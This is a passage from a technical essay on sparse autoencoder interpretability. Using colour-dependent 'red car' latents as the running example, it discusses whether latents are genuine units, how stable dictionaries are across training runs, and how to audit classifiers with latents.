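| It matches a human concept | Compare its activations with the label on varied images | Whether the label covers the right colours |
| The model uses it | Change the latent and measure the output | What activates the latent, but not what the latent affects |
| Any good dictionary would contain it | Train more dictionaries and look for a match | Nothing, unless one repeats the test in each dictionary |

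A latent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Korznikov and colleagues fixed every decoder direction at a random value in some of the SAEs they trained on a language model. Two such SAEs with different random values would have almost no directions in common, so their latents can't be units in the third sense. Yet at one sparsity setting, the single latent that best predicted a property of a text, such as its sentiment, scored 0.70, the same as in an ordinary SAE. Guessing would score 0.50. Among 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by chance.

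Editing separated ordinary SAEs from those with random directions more clearly. In one task, the researchers changed latents to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken in the city. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74 on such tasks, and the random SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62. The random SAEs' score is still high enough that a successful edit is only moderate evidence for a unit. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. Before reading much into a trained latent that matches "red", researchers should check how well the best latent in a random dictionary matches it.

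### "Red car" as one unit or two

A "car" latent that misses blue cars arguably either has the wrong label or is not a unit at all. This argument rests on the ideal that each neuron in an image classifier would respond to one specific thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, quotes this ideal from *Toy Models of Superposition*, an earlier paper on small neural networks. Relabelling the latent "red car" would not satisfy the ideal, because the new label combines two things.

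*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines this ideal precisely. A set of units is canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit splits into smaller ones. In the paper's example, a small dictionary describes three colours and three shapes with six latents, and a larger one uses nine, one for each combination. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary for the same reason that it favours "red car" latents, even though a "blue square" latent splits into "blue" and "square" and so is not atomic.

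This example is only a diagram, and the experiments used two language models. For one of them, GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE to reconstruct the decoder directions of 49,152 latents. It used about four of its 2,304 entries for each latent. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into entries for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. To test the breakdowns, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of the active entries, and it picked the matching latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. However, the second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

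A narrow latent may reflect a real distinction in the model even if its label is wrong. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found a latent in DINOv2 that fires on barbers but not on their customers. "Person" would be a bad label for it, but few people would call it meaningless. A latent for red fire engines could likewise help a classifier tell fire engines from other lorries.

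Applying the method of Leask and colleagues to a vision SAE would help to decide between these views. Write the direction of a "red car" latent as

d_red car = a d_red + b d_car + r,

where r is whatever the other two directions leave over. If d_red and d_car are perpendicular and all three directions have length 1, then a = b = 0.6 means that red and car account for 72 per cent of the squared length and r for 28 per cent. A small r would suggest that the latent exists mainly to save an active place. A large r that recurs in other dictionaries would suggest that the encoder represents red cars as more than the sum of red and car. To show that the model uses the combination, one would still have to change r and measure the effect on the output. Even if r is zero, a later layer could compute something specific to red cars from the two separate directions.

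Sometimes neither the argument nor the reply applies, because the latent fails for a reason internal to the dictionary. In absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one. For example, if the direction of a "blue car" latent already includes the direction for cars, the general "car" latent can switch off on blue cars without harming the reconstruction. The label "car" then describes what the general latent contributes to the reconstruction but not when it fires. To detect absorption, one can recolour a car blue and check whether "blue car" switches on as "car" switches off, and whether a linear probe for cars gives the same result on both images. If the probe's result is the same, the encoder still represents the blue car as a car.

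### Groups of latents as the unit

Another response is that latents should be interpreted in groups rather than tested one at a time. In their work on concept manifolds, Bhalla and colleagues treat the group of latents that covers a manifold as the unit to interpret. Leask and colleagues cite a similar case in GPT-2, where a cluster of latents together reconstructs the days of the week as a cycle. If hue works like this in a vision encoder, then a "red" latent covers one stretch of a circle of hues, and its failure under recolouring shows where that stretch ends.

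Smith's essay supports part of this view. It distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that networks represent many features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent essentially all features this way. Smith considers the weak hypothesis well supported, but points out that finding many of these directions is not strong evidence for the strong one. Smith has since written that the essay's title should have said the strong hypothesis "is wrong". One can therefore accept that a "wheel" latent is a unit without assuming that every latent involving colour is one.

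The group view is hard to refute if the group can grow after each failure. If neither the "red car" latent nor the "blue car" latent responds to green cars, researchers can always find a "green car" latent, or something close enough, and add it. Smith similarly objects that defenders of the feature hypothesis could answer counterexamples by making their definition of "feature" vaguer. A fair test of a colour group would fix its members using one set of images, then measure on another set how well they predict hue and whether editing them together changes only colour.

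### Colour dependence that comes from the SAE

Alternatively, the encoder may represent cars in much the same way whatever their colour, and the SAE may introduce the difference. Three groups of researchers have identified ways in which SAEs give a distorted or inconsistent picture of a model. None of them recoloured images, so applying their findings to colour is an extrapolation.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on the vectors that CLIP and three similar models produce for images and captions. Nearly all of the heavily used latents fired on only images or only text, yet many latents had directions that barely separated images from text. The researchers attribute this to the sparsity step, which keeps only the highest scores. If captions score slightly higher than images on a latent, the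 cutoff can fall between their scores, so the latent fires only on captions.

The same could happen with paint. Suppose red cars score between 5.1 and 5.3 on a latent, blue cars score between 4.7 and 4.9, and the cut is at 5.0. The latent fires on every red car and no blue one, so its retention rate is zero, even though no score falls by more than about 11 per cent. Measuring the scores before the cut is applied would show how small the drop is.

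Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond SAEs* that an SAE's encoder, which computes all the activations in one step, often misses the ones that would best reconstruct the input. They tested this on artificial data with known features by keeping a trained dictionary fixed and searching for the best activations separately for each input. For a ReLU SAE with 3,072 features, this raised the correlation between the activations and the true values from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 features, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17, because the dictionary itself was poor.

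One can do the same with a recoloured photograph. If the SAE's encoder leaves the "car" latent off but the search turns it on, the encoder's shortcut caused the failure. If the latent stays off after the search, the cause may be absorption, a poor dictionary or a real change in the vision model.

The dictionary is the third source of distortion. Fel and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs can place their directions anywhere in the vector space, including where there are no data, and that small differences in training then produce different dictionaries. They did not study whether directions in regions without data are more sensitive to colour.

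The SAE is not the only possible source of colour dependence. In a test that did not involve an SAE, CLIP's accuracy on fruit and vegetables fell by about 30 percentage points when their colours were unusual. If a car latent does not respond to blue cars, someone who uses it to detect cars will miss them, even if the SAE causes all of the latent's colour dependence.

### How reproducible dictionaries are

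The third meaning of "unit" is the easiest to test, because one can simply train the SAE again from a different random start, or seed. Fel and colleagues match each direction d_i in one dictionary with a different direction in the other and choose the matching π that gives the highest average cosine similarity:

S = max_π (1/n) Σ_i d_i · d′_π(i).

A score of 1 means the two dictionaries contain the same directions. The table gives results for dictionaries of 2,000 entries on DINOv2. JumpReLU is an SAE with a learned threshold for each latent, and convex NMF is an older method that doesn't train a neural network.

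| Method | Stability across seeds | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.54 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.54 | 89.9% |
| ReLU SAE | 0.71 | 83.9% |
| Convex NMF | 0.93 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.93 | 89.3% |

Fel and colleagues take a stability of about 0.5 to mean, roughly, that half the concepts survive retraining and half are new. The average alone doesn't show this, since it would be the same if every latent had a partner with a similarity of 0.5. They do report, as an example, that the second most important latent for recognising rabbits in one run had no close match in another.

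Their own method, the archetypal SAE, builds every direction from real data. They first summarise the encoder's vectors by 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix C. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ.

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of cluster centres. The relaxed version adds a small correction Λ of limited length, which brings reconstruction close to that of a TopK SAE.

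The large gain in stability may come partly from how the dictionary is initialised. In the published pseudocode, the dictionary starts as a selection of the cluster centres, so runs that share the same centres start with the same dictionary. Other evidence suggests that the method also produces latents that detect objects more accurately. In collages of four objects, the best latent for each object detected it with about 94 per cent accuracy on DINOv2, compared with 81 per cent for a TopK SAE, when both dictionaries had exactly as many entries as there were kinds of object.

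A dictionary's average stability can also be low even when its most active latents are stable. Papadimitriou and colleagues found a stability of about 0.16 across all 4,096 latents, but about 0.92 for the 512 that were most active on average, which accounted for 99 per cent of the total activation. A common latent for red could therefore be reproducible even if most other latents are not. Latents for an object in one particular colour are likely to be less reproducible, because red cars, for example, are rarer than either cars or red things.

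Choi and colleagues compared seven methods under matched conditions, on CLIP, DINOv2 and two small language models. Their own method searches for the best activations throughout training and discourages similar latents from firing together. Its average stability was 0.84, 17.6 per cent above the average of about 0.71 for six kinds of SAE. In CLIP dictionaries of 12,288 entries, about 9,000 of its latents had a similarity above 0.7 across runs, compared with 4,000 for a ReLU SAE. The comparison did not include archetypal SAEs.

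A high stability score can also be misleading. When Choi and colleagues removed the part of their method that discourages similar latents, stability on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were near-duplicates. On artificial data, methods that were more stable across runs also recovered the true directions better (a correlation of 0.90). The researchers note that stability doesn't prove the directions are correct, since several runs can produce the same error.

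A smaller dictionary can also entirely miss some information that a larger one captures. Leask and colleagues moved latents from a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 entries into one with 768. About 657 of the larger dictionary's latents had no close counterpart in the smaller one, and adding these tended to improve the smaller dictionary's reconstruction. A vision dictionary without a latent for turquoise might likewise be too small, even if the encoder represents turquoise well.

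### When two latents count as the same

All of these figures depend on how one decides that two latents match. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three criteria: whether the latents have the same decoder direction, whether they fire on the same inputs, and whether removing them has the same effect on the model's output. They prove that the first two can disagree completely. For activations h_j and h_k, they measure similarity of firing by

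ρ = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²] E[h_k²]),

where E is the average over inputs. Suppose "red car" and "blue car" both have the direction for cars, and a separate latent supplies the colour. Their decoder similarity is 1, but they never fire on the same patch, so ρ = 0.

If one run has a single "car" latent and another run splits it into four latents for different colours, each with a quarter of the squared activation, then each of the four has ρ = √(1/4) = 0.5 with the original. A cut-off of 0.7 would leave the "car" latent without a match, although the four together account for all of its squared activation. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this by using optimal transport, which allows one latent to match several. It assigns each latent mass in proportion to its average squared activation, then finds the way of moving the mass from one dictionary to the other that minimises the total distance moved.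 In this example, it would send a quarter of the "car" latent's mass to each colour's latent.

In experiments on language models, a latent for family words in one SAE sent 98.75 per cent of its mass to a single latent in another SAE, but made up only 55 per cent of that second latent's mass. The first latent was almost contained in the second, which also covered other material. A "red car" latent might be contained in a "car" latent in the same way.

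How well SAEs agree also depends on the inputs. In the smallest model, the same SAEs agreed less on texts about families than on texts about animals. Two vision SAEs might therefore agree well on ordinary photographs but poorly on recoloured ones, so it makes sense to compare them on both.

### Retraining and recolouring test different things

A latent can pass a recolouring test, which changes the image but not the dictionary, and fail a retraining test, which changes only the dictionary. The reverse is also possible.

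Suppose every run, whatever its seed, produces a latent for red with nearly the same direction. This latent switches off whenever a red object turns blue, and it is a good candidate for a reproducible unit because it responds to colour in this way.

For the opposite case, suppose one run has a latent for whole cars, and another has separate latents for wheels, doors and windscreens. All four ignore paint colour, so they pass the recolouring test, but none of the part latents closely matches the whole-car latent. Choi and colleagues found a similar difference between two of their CLIP dictionaries, although it came from dictionary size rather than the seed. A golden retriever latent in the smaller dictionary corresponded to six latents in the larger one, for features such as fur, tails and muzzles.

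A result about colour can fail to reproduce between training runs of a sparse autoencoder. One run might learn a colour-invariant "car" latent, and the next might learn four latents for cars of different colours. The statement that the model has a colour-invariant car feature would then be true only of the first dictionary, although the encoder is the same in both cases. A claim about the encoder therefore needs evidence from several dictionaries, or from a probe or an edit that doesn't depend on any of them.

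### Labels, audits and monitors

A label should include the colours that the tests support. "Car (red, white and grey; not blue)" is clumsy, but a user who saw only "car" would not know that the latent fails on blue cars. It also helps to record the dictionary size and how many retrained dictionaries contain a matching latent. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task. For a study of colour, that might be a size at which colour and object have separate latents.

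To find out whether a classifier relies on colour, it is safer to start with the classifier than with the latents. One recolours the images and measures how much the class scores change. The latents can then help to explain the change. If the score is v · x, where x is the encoder's vector and v is the class's weight vector, then

v · Δx = Σ_i (v · d_i) Δz_i + v · Δe.

The sum gives each latent's share, and the last term is the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose painting a fire engine blue lowers its score by 2.0, and the latents account for 1.2 of this. An analysis of the latents alone would miss the remaining 0.8, so the classifier could still depend on colour even if no important colour latent were found.

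Fel and colleagues measured how well latents line up with a classifier by finding, for each class, the dictionary direction closest to the classifier's weight vector. For a vision transformer and a dictionary of 32,000 latents, the average similarity was 0.29 for a TopK SAE and 0.50 for the best archetypal SAE. At a similarity of 0.29, one latent accounts for only about 8 per cent of the squared length of the weight vector. Several latents together may account for much more, which is a reason to add up their effects instead of auditing only the closest one.

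Monitoring raises a similar problem. Suppose a system counts fire engines by checking whether one latent fires, and that latent fires on 95 per cent of red fire engines but only 20 per cent of yellow ones. If a tenth of the fire engines are yellow and the rest are red, the overall detection rate is 87.5 per cent, which can look acceptable despite the failure on yellow ones. The test set needs enough yellow fire engines to measure their detection rate separately.

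Several latents usually identify an image class better than one. Choi and colleagues tested this on six datasets, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. With a ReLU SAE on CLIP, the best single latent scored 0.48 and the best five scored 0.55. On DINOv2, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.53. The study didn't vary colour, so it is unknown whether the extra latents would help detect yellow fire engines. Retraining the SAE also means rebuilding the monitor, because the latent with the same number in the new dictionary may respond to something else.
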